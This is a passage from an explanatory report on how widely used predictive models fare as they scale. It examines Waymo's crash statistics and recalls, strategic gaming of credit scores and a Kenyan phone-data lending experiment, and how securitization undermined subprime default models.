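| Up to December 2025 | 170.7 | 122 | 0.71 | 48 | 0.28 |
| Added by the March 2026 report | 49.9 | 34 | 0.68 | 18 | 0.36 |
| Added by the June 2026 report | 50.7 | 27 | 0.53 | 14 | 0.28 |

Neither rate shows a lasting rise, although Waymo added 100 million miles in six months. The apparent fall to 0.53 could be luck, since the cars had 27 crashes and would have had about 36 at a rate of 0.71. They would have had about 72 if that rate had doubled, so these figures rule out a large loss of safety. In CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), Waymo says its results stayed consistent as the service expanded, which is a fair description of the five cities in its data.

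Comparisons with Waymo's earliest figures are less reliable. The rise from 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, measured at 7.1 million miles, to the later 0.71 is weak evidence of decay, because the earlier rate is based on only three crashes. The method also changed in October 2024. According to the release notes in Waymo (2025), the company began to count injuries of unknown severity, which raised its own total, and to weight the human benchmark toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The 73% in the first row of the table predates both changes.

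### Changes in where the cars drive

The mix of cities where Waymo drives has changed, which matters because its cars crash at different rates in different places. As of June 2024, they had driven 15.4 million miles in Phoenix, 5.9 million in San Francisco, 855,000 in Los Angeles and 14,000 in Austin, according to The Verge Today. Phoenix's share of all miles fell from 69% then to 34% by June 2026.

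| City | Miles to December 2025 (millions) | Miles to June 2026 (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles, December | Injury crashes per million miles, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 68.6 | 92.1 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| San Francisco | 53.5 | 82.4 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Los Angeles | 37.9 | 67.1 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 10.7 | 21.1 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Atlanta | – | 8.6 | – | 0.81 |

The rate fell in all four cities for which Waymo had published December figures. If the mix of those cities had stayed as it was in December, the overall rate would have fallen by about 8%, to 0.66. It fell by about 6%, because expansion into places with higher crash rates offset a little of the improvement. This pattern fits the Good–Turing argument, under which a system that learns meets fewer surprises on streets it knows and more when it enters new ones. Both effects are small here, though, and either could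 be due to chance.

Easier streets could also explain some of the gain. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco fell 10% over the same six months, from 7.47 injury crashes per million miles to 6.71. Because the company weights the benchmark by where its cars drive, a fall of that size may mean they had moved into quieter parts of the Bay Area. Waymo's own rate in San Francisco fell 13%, so adjusting for the streets removes most of the gain.

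In Los Angeles, by contrast, the cumulative rate of airbag crashes rose from 0.21 to 0.28 per million miles as total mileage grew by 77%. There were 8 crashes in the first 37.9 million miles and 11 in the next 29.2 million, too few to distinguish a real decline in safety from bad luck.

Waymo also updated the software throughout. Its safety page reasonably pools the miles from every version since the service began, because splitting them would leave too few crashes in each group. So we can't conclude from a steady crash rate that the cars learned from their extra miles. Engineers may have improved the software in ways that had little to do with the growth in use, and a version that was never updated might have done much worse in the same cities.

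### The insurers' study

Waymo's crash counts come from federally required reports, and outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculations. But Waymo chose the method. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent comparison for IIHS that uses a different method.

The main obstacle was that driverless car companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, whereas people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers took federal reports from Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies for 2021 to 2024 and removed hundreds of duplicates, along with incidents that weren't crashes on public roads. They then read the description of each remaining crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. Of 736 crashes with the automation engaged, 22% met this standard. These included 89 Waymo crashes, 64 of which happened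 with no human driver.

Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million driverless miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate was 68% lower overall, 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, based on a small number of miles.

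Apart from Austin, where the sample is small, San Francisco's result differs most from Waymo's own data. Waymo's figures to June 2026 show a 90% reduction in injury crashes there, the largest of its five cities. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the 35% may reflect inconsistent police reporting. Waymo similarly reports in its release notes that California police records miss many crashes that only damage property. Missing human crashes would make human drivers look safer than they are and shrink Waymo's apparent advantage. But Los Angeles is also in California and has a 71% reduction, so a statewide gap in the records can't be the whole explanation. San Francisco's police may record fewer minor crashes than those in Los Angeles, or Waymo's cars may have been worse at avoiding minor crashes on San Francisco's streets.

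If Waymo's cars perform worse when they enter a new city, the effect would be most visible in Austin, where Waymo was still testing and had not yet opened a full public service. The 4% excess is consistent with such an effect, but the sample is too small to establish it. Any effect didn't last, at least for injuries, because by June 2026 Waymo's data for Austin showed an injury-crash rate 84% below the human benchmark.

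The study is good evidence that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of growth, because it gives a single average for a period that ended before Waymo had driven four-fifths of its current miles. Teoh and colleagues also warn that nobody can keep reading crash reports one by one as the number of driverless cars grows.

Crash rates also need careful interpretation because they depend partly on other people's driving. Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. In Waymo's data to June 2026, front-to-rear collisions made up 88 of about 183 injury crashes, while intersection collisions made up only 15, compared with about 404 expected of human drivers. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* notes that a car has little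 room to avoid being hit from behind. A large part of the remaining crash rate would therefore change little if Waymo's software became somewhat better or worse.

### School buses, floods and construction zones

Some of Waymo's best-known failures hardly affect its crash rate. In the autumn of 2025 its cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October after an incident in Georgia. NHTSA later wrote to Waymo that the Austin school district had documented 19 violations by late November (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

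Waymo's first fixes did not stop its cars from illegally passing stopped school buses. The company told the district in a letter on 5 November that software updates had resolved the problem, but five of the 19 violations came after that letter, according to Community Impact (2025). Waymo repeated the claim on 17 November, and another of its cars passed a stopped bus on 1 December. Four days later the company announced a recall, which for a driverless car means a formal notice to the regulator and a software update. Waymo said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient and refused to suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026).

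Violations continued after the recall. Education Week (2026) reported that the district had documented 23 by late January, when a second federal agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, opened its own investigation. The updates seem to have made violations less frequent, with 20 by the start of December and about three in the following seven weeks, though the winter holiday accounts for some of that drop.

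Waymo's cars had driven around 100 million miles by then, and they evidently recognised the school buses, because they stopped or began to stop before moving off too early. Unfamiliar inputs therefore don't explain the violations. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covered software from the release of 20 August 2025 until the release of 5 November. That start date suggests that an update introduced the fault or made it worse. If so, the cause was a change to the model, and the growth of the service only exposed the faulty software to more buses. Austin's buses also carry cameras, so the district could document violations that might have gone unnoticed elsewhere.

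The floods better fit the idea of expansion into unfamiliar conditions. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded 40 mph road in San Antonio, a city not yet included in the company's crash comparisons. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep and drove on at reduced speed. SFist (2026) reports that the water swept the car into a creek, and also mentions videos of Waymo cars stalled on flooded streets in Austin. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

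On the day of the accident, Waymo began keeping its cars off fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that engineers were still working on a permanent software fix. In the weighted sum for accuracy, the restriction lowers the *share* of cases the software handles badly but leaves its accuracy on them unchanged. A search engine or a chatbot has fewer opportunities than a taxi company to turn cases away, so not every product can cope with growth this way.

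A third recall covered almost 3,900 cars that could drive into construction zones on freeways, according to TechSpot. Freeways were a new kind of road for the service, and Waymo leaves them out of its crash comparisons because it has driven too few miles on them. Each of the three recalls covered more vehicles than the last, mostly because the fleet had grown and a fault in the shared software affects nearly every car.

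### Unfamiliar cases that the crash data miss

*Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, August 2026) described cars that kept meeting situations they weren't prepared to handle as the company spread to 15 American cities. Growth could raise the number of such incidents even if their rate per mile were falling. The published data can't show whether the rate is rising or falling, because they cover only five of the cities. The other ten are the newest, where the cars should meet the most unfamiliar situations. Waymo adds a city to its comparison only after its cars have driven enough miles there. In Atlanta, the latest addition, they had driven 5.4 million miles by the time Waymo first published the city's rates.

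Incidents without a collision are also missing from the federal data. A school-bus violation doesn't count as a crash unless the car hits something. The Verge Today reports that a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, and that such delays rarely show up in the data.

Waymo's cars can also request information from remote workers in confusing situations. The crash rate therefore depends on both the software and the workers, and it might not rise even if the software encountered more unfamiliar situations. The number of requests per mile would measure novelty much more directly, but Waymo's safety page doesn't include it. If that number fell within each city as the miles added up, it would be strong evidence for the Good–Turing pattern.

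Waymo's next expansions will be a harder test. El Español reports that the company plans to carry passengers in Madrid in 2027 and expand to Toronto in 2028. None of the cities in Waymo's crash data gets much snow, so we can infer very little from the 271.3 million miles about how often its cars will meet something new in a Canadian winter.

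## Why does a popular model attract gaming, and can it be designed against?

People often change their behavior when they know that a model will be used to judge them. The standard theory of this is *strategic classification*, which Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues introduced in a 2015 paper of the same name. The paper describes a game in which an institution first publishes a rule that accepts some people and rejects others. Each person sees the rule and can then change their features, which takes money or effort.

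Write x for a person's original features, y for the features they present, c(x, y) for the cost of the change and g for the value of acceptance. The person chooses the y that maximises

g × f(y) − c(x, y)

where f(y) is 1 if the rule accepts y and 0 if it rejects it. People whom the rule already accepts have no reason to change. People whom it rejects will change if the cheapest way to pass costs less than g.

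The institution tries to choose a rule f that maximises the probability that f(Δ(x)) = h(x), where x is a person's original features, Δ(x) is what they will present, and h(x) is the correct decision given x. A rule that fits past data perfectly can do badly by this standard, because the people in those data weren't trying to pass that rule. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

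### The same score at ten lenders

Suppose applicants' true credit scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and only those scoring 50 or more will repay. Faking each extra point costs 0.1, and a loan from one lender is worth 0.2. If one lender accepts everyone who shows a score of 50, applicants will fake up to 2 points (0.2 / 0.1). Everyone between 48 and 50 then gets a loan they won't repay, so the lender is wrong about 2% of applicants.

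Now suppose ten lenders use the same score. Faking a point still costs 0.1, because applicants only have to do it once, but a passing score now brings ten loans and is worth 2.0. Applicants will therefore fake up to 20 points, and everyone whose true score is between 30 and 50 passes. The error rises to 20%, although only the value of passing has changed.

In this example, gaming grows with how much each applicant depends on the model, not with the number of applicants. If one lender had ten times as many applicants of the same kind, each would still gain 0.2 by passing, and the error would stay at 2%. But each new user of a spam filter makes evasion more valuable, because a message that gets past the filter can reach all of its users.

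The tenfold increase is an upper limit for most borrowers, since somebody who needs one mortgage gains little from a second approval. But passing still becomes more valuable as more lenders adopt a score, because an applicant who fails has fewer other lenders to try, and none if every mortgage lender uses it. The effort saved also depends on the lenders looking at the same features. If they use ten unrelated models, the applicant may have to fake ten different sets.

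Popularity can make gaming a model easier as well as more valuable. It takes effort to work out what a model rewards, but people can share what they learn. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a quick Google search suggesting that more than 50,000 websites contained the phrase "hack your credit score".

### The cost of raising the bar

The lender can allow for gaming by requiring a higher score. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives an example in which raising the bar from 50 to 52 restores perfect accuracy. The same change works for the single lender here, because everyone with a true score of 50 can reach 52 without spending more than the loan is worth, and nobody below 50 can. Ten lenders would need a bar of 70.

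| Lenders using the score | Points worth faking | Error with the bar at 50 | Bar that restores accuracy | Cost to qualified applicants at that bar, per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2% | 52 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 10 | 10% | 60 | 5 |
| 10 | 20 | 20% | 70 | 20 |
| 25 | 50 | 50% | 100 | 125 |

The last column shows how much people who deserve a loan must spend on faking points to get one. At a bar of 70, the 20 people in every hundred with true scores between 50 and 70 fake an average of 10 points each, which costs 1.0 per person and 20 in total. This total grows with the square of the number of lenders, because more people have to fake and each of them has to fake more. If the bar stayed at 50, unqualified applicants would spend the same total instead.

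With more than 25 lenders, no bar on this scale restores accuracy. With 30, for example, applicants could fake 60 points, so anyone with a true score above 40 could reach 100.

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) proves a general version of this trade-off. For a broad class of cost functions, if an institution moves first and chooses the rule that is best for itself, individuals bear a heavier burden than in any other equilibrium of the game. The paper also finds that making a classifier more robust to gaming widens the gap between the burdens on advantaged and disadvantaged groups. A lender that judges its model only by accuracy would not notice either effect.

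### When some people can fake more easily than others

In the example, a higher bar restores accuracy only because faking a point costs every applicant the same. Suppose instead that ten lenders share the score, and that faking a point costs half the applicants 0.1 and the other half 1.0, whatever their true scores. The first half can fake 20 points and the second half only 2. Raising the bar from 50 to 52 then reduces the error from 11% to 9%.

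Raising the bar further doesn't improve accuracy. Between 52 and 70, each extra point keeps out equal numbers of unqualified applicants who can fake easily and qualified ones who can't. At 70 the error is still 9%, but it now consists entirely of qualified applicants in the second group, with true scores between 50 and 68, whom the lenders reject. Accuracy is the same at 52 and 70, so the lenders can't use it to choose between the two rules.

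Differences in what people stand to gain cause the same problem, because someone who badly needs a loan will fake more points than someone who would merely like one. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) extends the theory to people who value acceptance differently.

Differences in how easily applicants can raise their scores can also help a lender, if qualified applicants find it easier. If every qualified applicant in the example could fake 20 points and every unqualified one only 2, any bar from 52 to 70 would separate them perfectly. Björkegren and his co-authors make this point too, drawing on the economist Michael Spence's theory of job-market signals. But the lender has to know who finds gaming easy, not only how easy it is on average.

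### Can a computer find the best rule?

A real model uses many features, and its designer has to choose how much weight to give each of them. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for what they call *separable* costs, which have the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

One example is a school that judges applicants by the number of books at home. An applicant with 50 books would have to buy 50 more to reach 100, but going from 100 to 50 costs nothing. With costs like these, the method can get arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy using a manageable number of examples with known answers.

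*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* objects that separable costs are unrealistic, because they imply that moving between any two sets of features is free in at least one direction. This makes sense for a pile of books, which anyone can shrink for free, but less sense for two loan applicants, one with more savings and the other with more years in the same job, because neither could acquire the other's features for free.

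For general cost functions, Hardt and colleagues proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore also considers the more modest goal of finding a locally optimal rule.

Useful rules can exist for ordinary cases even when the problem is hard in the worst case. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated what a spammer would lose by changing each attribute of a message. For example, removing a link to malware defeats the purpose of the message. Their classifier outperformed a standard one even when there was only a little gaming and their estimates of these losses were wrong. But the researchers assumed the amount of gaming, so the test doesn't show how real people would respond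 to the new rule.

### An experiment in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, report what they believe is the first test of such a rule on people with a real reason to game it. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 facts about how each person used their phone. The app imitated the Kenyan lending apps that use phone data to decide who gets a loan. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants according to what the app predicted about them.

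They began by measuring how people normally used their phones and how easily they could change each habit. In some weeks participants got a flat payment, and in others they got offers such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. Participants changed their behavior roughly in proportion to the reward. This supports the link between stakes and gaming in the lender example, at least for rewards of up to a few dollars.

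The researchers assumed that d extra actions cost a person ½cd², so each extra action is more trouble than the last. For outgoing texts c was about 0.035 cents and for outgoing calls 0.48 cents, so the trouble of ten extra texts comes to under 2 cents and that of ten extra calls to 24 cents. A person who gets β cents per action will add β/c actions, because any further action would be more trouble than it is worth.

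A standard model chooses the weight β that best fits people's normal behavior. The *robust* model chooses the weight that will fit best after people have responded to it. With a single behavior x, it minimises the average of

[y − α − β(x + β/cᵢ)]²

where y is the payment the researchers would make if they knew the truth about a person, α is a constant, and cᵢ is how hard that person finds it to change the behavior. If cᵢ were the same for everyone, all the scores would shift by the same amount and α could absorb the shift, just as a higher bar does when all applicants pay the same to fake a point. Errors arise because some people can shift more than others. In Nairobi, people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behavior as people at the 10th.

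Habits that were easy to change on average also differed most between people, so the robust model generally relied on them less. Higher earners tended to make more calls and send fewer texts, so the standard rule for guessing income paid 0.625 cents per outgoing call and deducted 0.395 cents per text sent. The robust rule kept most of the payment for calls (0.542 cents) but deducted only 0.107 cents per text, plus another 0.121 cents if the text was sent in the evening.

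In the last part of the experiment, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) in a week if the app guessed, for example, that they were high earners. The researchers randomly chose each person's rule and whether that person could see the formula. According to their online appendix, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), they rounded the published formulas because focus groups had trouble with decimals. People who saw the formula also got a calculator that showed what they would earn for different amounts of calling and texting.

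The table shows the root mean squared error for all the guessed characteristics combined. This measures the typical gap between what a person received and what they should have received.

| Condition | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Normal behavior, with no reward for changing it | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward, formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward, formula shown | $4.64 | $4.13 |

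When nobody had a reason to game the formula, the robust rule was about 8 cents, or 2%, less accurate. When participants could see the formula, it was 51 cents, or 11%, more accurate. If these figures held elsewhere, the robust rule would have the lower average squared error if people saw the formula and could profit from it in more than about 11% of cases. A lender that expects its formula to become known would therefore accept a small loss of accuracy to protect against a larger one.

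The size of the benefit is uncertain. When the formula was shown, the difference was statistically significant for all the characteristics together (p = 0.021), but not for income alone (p = 0.495). The researchers' model also greatly overestimated the damage from gaming. For the standard rule with the formula shown, it predicted an error of $7.78, but the measured error was $4.64. Its prediction for the robust rule was much closer, at $4.02 compared with a measured $4.13.

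Phone use was also a poor predictor to begin with, explaining only about 3% of the variation in income, so a bank with a better model would have more accuracy to lose. The researchers varied the rewards but not the number of institutions using the score, so the experiment tests only part of the argument about popularity.

A designer who copies this approach has to find out how easily people can change each feature, and a field experiment is an expensive way to do so. Björkegren and colleagues also asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to rewards for different behaviors. The difficulty of changing each behavior, as implied by these guesses, had a correlation of 0.30 with the measured difficulty. In simulations, a robust rule based on the guesses predicted one of two characteristics substantially better than the standard rule did and made little difference for the other. *Strategic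 Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) proposes another way, in which the institution doesn't know how hard it is for people to change their features and learns from how they respond to one rule after another.

### Keeping the rule secret

In the Kenyan results, showing people the formula raised the standard rule's error by 23%. Publishing the robust rule instead led to an error 9.3% higher than that of the hidden standard rule. The robust rule therefore avoided more than half of the error added by publishing the formula, but it was still less accurate than a hidden standard rule.

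Secrecy worked because participants didn't know what to change. When they could see the formula, 75% of the estimated changes in behavior were in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 39% when it was hidden. Without the formula, participants who wanted to look like high earners made fewer calls on average, which was the wrong change.

However, this was close to the best case for secrecy. The researchers never gave anyone a hidden formula for a characteristic after showing them one for it, and each challenge lasted less than a week. Real applicants can experiment for much longer. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg story about a man who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for several months, worked out its algorithm, took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

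Hardt and colleagues considered secrecy an unreliable defence because information can leak and outsiders can learn about a rule from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies the case where people never see the rule and have to estimate it from samples. A popular model makes more decisions, so it gives outsiders more examples to learn from. The most popular models would therefore be the hardest to keep secret, and they are also the ones people gain most by gaming.

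Secrecy has drawbacks unrelated to accuracy. The European Union's data protection law requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions. An applicant who doesn't know why a lender rejected her can't find out what would make her a better borrower. Many companies combine secrecy with regular retraining, but in some of Björkegren and colleagues' simulations, retraining only alternated between bad rules.

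On some services, people act strategically because they distrust what the model will do with their data. A person may skip a video they would enjoy to avoid getting dozens more like it. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry argue in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* that if a platform measures users in less obvious ways, the two sides will keep adapting to each other, and that it can get better data by removing the reason to act strategically. They suggest letting users choose between algorithms and give feedback. This could work for a video service, whose users want accurate recommendations. It is much less promising for a lender, because an applicant who can't repay a loan still benefits in the short run if the lender approves it by mistake.

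### Gaming and real improvement

Some people respond to a rule by becoming what the institution is looking for. For example, parents might buy books to influence a model of student success, and their child might then read them. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that sets premiums by a car's safety features and colour, both of which are correlated with claims. Adding safety features lowers both the premium and the risk of a claim, but choosing another colour lowers only the premium. The 2020 version of the Kenyan study makes a similar distinction, citing work by Kleinberg and Raghavan.

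The effect of popularity depends on whether people fake their scores or actually improve. If the ten lenders keep their bar of 50, but nobody can fake a score and a real improvement costs 0.1 a point, everyone between 30 and 50 becomes a borrower who will repay. The lenders make no errors, and the share of good borrowers rises from 50% to 70%. With one lender, it would have risen only to 52%. Higher stakes lead people to do more of whichever costs less, so a widely used model can do more good than an obscure one if improving is easier than faking.

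This suggests that models should rely on features that cause the outcome. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) shows when such a model can avoid errors altogether. In its example, income affects whether a person repays a loan, while education predicts repayment only because education and repayment both depend on something the bank can't see, such as family background.

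For example, suppose that people from rich families will repay if their income is at least 40 and everyone else will repay if it is at least 60. The bank can't observe family wealth, so it can't tell which applicants with incomes between 40 and 60 will repay, and it sets the bar at 60. If a loan is valuable enough for people to raise their incomes by 20, everyone in the uncertain range moves up to 60 and repays. People who remain below 40 would have defaulted, so the bank is right to reject them. If more lenders adopt the rule and the stakes rise, more people reach 60, and they also repay. The bank still makes no errors at these higher stakes, where the rule based on fakeable scores failed.

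The conditions are hard to meet. The hidden factor must matter only within a limited range, and everyone in that range must be able and willing to leave it. If applicants were willing to raise their income by only 10 to get a loan, the bank would reject people with incomes between 40 and 50, including those from rich families who would have repaid. The proof also assumes that the causal features and the hidden factor completely determine the outcome, but in real lending almost anyone can default after falling ill or losing a job.

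When these conditions fail, a model restricted to causes is still protected against some changes in people's behavior, but it loses the predictive information in the other features. Góis and colleagues divide a model's error into a part that comes from bias under the new conditions and a part that comes from leaving out features. Using only causal features is better when it reduces the first part by more than it increases the second. They tested their theory only on synthetic data.

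Kühne and colleagues show that a model can use some *effects* of the outcome as well as its causes, provided that people can't manipulate those effects. They prove that, for two common types of goal people might have, the resulting predictor is at least as accurate as one based only on causes. People can still change the mix of inputs, P(X), but the relation between the chosen inputs and the answer, P(Y|X), stays the same.

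Using causal features may also reduce the social cost. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* assumes that the changes people make don't affect the true outcome, so everything they spend on passing is wasted. Góis and colleagues allow for changes that do improve the outcome and for later harm from gaming, such as defaulting on a loan the person couldn't afford. They find that people can be better off in the long run when the institution anticipates their response.

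### Checking what people claim

A cause of repayment, such as income, is useful to a lender only if the lender can observe it. An applicant who forges a payslip raises her recorded income but not her ability to repay. The theorem about causal features assumes that every change in recorded income is real, so a lender that relies on it has to verify applicants' incomes.

The lender example shows how much checking this might take. Suppose ten lenders with a bar of 50 check a random share q of the applicants who pass, always detect a fake, and reject anyone they catch. Passing is now worth only 2(1 − q) on average to someone who fakes, so applicants fake up to 20(1 − q) points. A share 1 − q of these fakers escape the check, which gives an error of

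20% × (1 − q)²

Checking half of the passing applicants reduces the error from 20% to 5%. The lenders would need to check about 68% to get back to the 2% error that a single lender had without any checks.

Penalties can replace many of these checks. If a faker who is caught also loses F, faking is no longer profitable once q reaches 2 / (2 + F). If the penalty equals the value of the ten loans, the lenders need to check only half of the applicants, and if it is nine times as large, they need to check only a tenth. A popular score has an advantage here because ten lenders that share it can also share the cost of each check, and exclusion from all ten is a heavier penalty than exclusion from one.

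Real checks miss some fakes and wrongly accuse some honest people, and heavy penalties make those accusations more harmful. Some features are also much harder to check than others. An employer can confirm a salary with a phone call, but a school would find it very hard to tell whether a child has read the books at home.

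## What has gaming done to models in wide use?

A mortgage lender can find out things about a borrower that no credit score contains, such as whether her employer is about to cut jobs. In the decade before the financial crisis of 2008, American lenders had less and less reason to ask, because they were selling more of their loans to investors. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, measured what this did to a model that predicts default. They used records of 2.9 million subprime mortgages issued between 1997 and 2006. (Subprime borrowers are mostly people with a recent credit problem, such as a missed payment.)

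### Why lenders stopped asking

*Securitization* means pooling loans and selling investors the right to the repayments. Lenders securitized about 30% of new subprime mortgages in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006. Investors received what economists call hard information, such as the borrower's FICO score (the standard American credit score) and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a percentage of the home's value). They could not verify soft information, such as a loan officer's suspicion that an appraiser had inflated the home's value. The price they paid for a loan therefore depended only on the hard information.

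A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose 100 applicants look identical on paper and each wants to borrow $100. Five of them will default and pay back nothing. An interview would identify them, at a cost of $1 per applicant. A lender that keeps all its loans can spend $100 on interviews and avoid losing $500. Now suppose it sells a random share α of its loans for $105 each. A bad loan then costs it only 100 − 105α on average, and the interviews are worth their cost only if

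5 × (100 − 105α) > 100

This holds as long as α is below about 76%. If the lender sells 30% of its loans, interviews still prevent $342 of losses. If it sells 85%, they prevent only $54, so the lender stops interviewing and lends to all 100 applicants.

A model fitted on the earlier loans would predict no defaults among borrowers like these, but 5% of them now default. The model fails because borrowers with the same credit score are now riskier as a group, a case of concept drift caused by the lenders' response to the market. Nobody altered the scores, and in the theory that Rajan and colleagues set out, nobody is deceived either, because investors expect careless lending and pay less for the loans.

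### What happened to interest rates

Soft information leaves no record, so Rajan and colleagues looked at interest rates for signs that it was disappearing. A lender that uses soft information will charge different rates to people with the same score. The FICO score and loan-to-value ratio together explained 3% of the variation in rates in 1997, 14% in 2000, 32% in 2003 and 50% in 2006.

This rise reflects both lost soft information and lenders charging more for differences that investors could see. A FICO score 100 points lower added about 0.4 percentage points to the interest rate in 1997 and 1.1 in 2006. This larger effect would raise the share of variation explained even if lenders used soft information as much as before.

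The spread of rates among people with the *same* score is better evidence. The standard deviation of those rates fell by about 0.15 percentage points a year for scores below 600 and 0.05 for higher scores, from an average of about 2 in both groups. This fits the theory, in which soft information matters most for borrowers who look weak on paper. It also counts against the idea that lenders had simply found cheaper funding and knowingly accepted riskier borrowers, because they would then have charged those borrowers more and the spread would have widened.

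### The default model

Rajan and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to 267,511 loans from 1997 to 2000. It predicted whether a borrower would default within two years from the FICO score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate, loan type and level of documentation. They applied the same model, without refitting it, to later loans. The predicted rates below are the actual rate minus the model's average error.

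| Year of loan | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Shortfall as a share of actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 25% |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 33% |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 42% |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 56% |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 70% |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 77% |

Between 2001 and 2004 the predicted default rate halved, while the actual rate fell only slightly. The average borrower's FICO score rose from 611 to 639, but these borrowers repaid less reliably than earlier borrowers with the same characteristics.

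The interest rate input may exaggerate the shortfall. The model treats a lower rate as a sign of a safer borrower, but American mortgage rates fell by about two percentage points for everyone between 2000 and 2003. A fall of that size cuts the model's predicted odds of default on a fully documented loan by about 37%. Some of the model's underprediction may therefore come from the general fall in rates rather than from careless lending.

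The errors were largest for borrowers with low FICO scores, as the theory predicts. A score 70 points lower was associated with an extra shortfall of about 0.9 percentage points in 2001 and 7.8 in 2006. This supports the theory only weakly, because a recession that doubled everyone's risk would also add the most defaults among the riskiest borrowers.

Comparing loans by documentation is more informative. Borrowers with full documentation had proved their income and assets, which left less for a loan officer to find out. Rajan and colleagues fitted separate models to the two kinds of loan and refitted them every year. In 2001 the errors were 3.4 percentage points for low-documentation loans and 3.8 for full-documentation loans. By 2006 they were 20.1 for low documentation and 9.8 for full. Lenders made both kinds of loan in largely the same zip codes, so a local fall in house prices would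 have affected both. But the comparison is fair only if both groups of borrowers were equally sensitive to a downturn, and people who can't document a steady income may be more exposed.

### The placebo test and house prices

If securitization caused the errors, a similar model should have worked while securitization was still low. Rajan and colleagues tested this on low-documentation loans by predicting defaults for 1999 from loans made in 1997 and 1998, and defaults for 2000 from loans made in the previous three years. The average errors were 0.9 and 1.0 percentage points, on actual default rates of 11.0% and 11.9%. Neither differed significantly from zero, and the errors didn't depend on the FICO score or the loan-to-value ratio. For fully documented loans, the error was about zero in 1999 but a statistically significant 1.8 points in 2000.

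The placebo test shows that default models of this type don't always fail within a year. It can't rule out other changes after 2000, such as the recession of 2001 or the later fall in house prices. To account for house prices, the researchers gave the model the actual change in each state's prices over the two years after the loan, which no forecaster could have known. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

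| Year of loan | Frozen model | Refitted every year | Refitted, with actual house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

Rajan and colleagues conclude that about half of the refitted model's error remains (59% for 2005 and 40% for 2006). Only a third of the frozen model's error remains for 2005, and a quarter for 2006.

Even this remainder may include some effect of house prices. State averages hide much larger falls in some cities, and most of the data came from years of rising prices, so it contained little evidence of what happens when they fall. On the other hand, the refitted model had an unfair advantage because it used the two-year outcomes of loans issued in 2005 to predict defaults on loans issued in 2006. A lender couldn't have known all those outcomes until the end of 2007.

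The smaller errors on loans from 2001 to 2004 are better evidence about lenders than the larger errors on later loans. National house prices were still rising in the two years after the earlier loans were made, and adding house prices to the model made little difference to its errors.

These figures come from the 2009 draft, and the percentages may have changed before publication. The published version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), keeps the central result that a model from the period of low securitization underpredicts later defaults, especially where soft information matters. It adds that the interest rate on a loan became a worse predictor of default as securitization increased.

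### Default models failed after the crisis too

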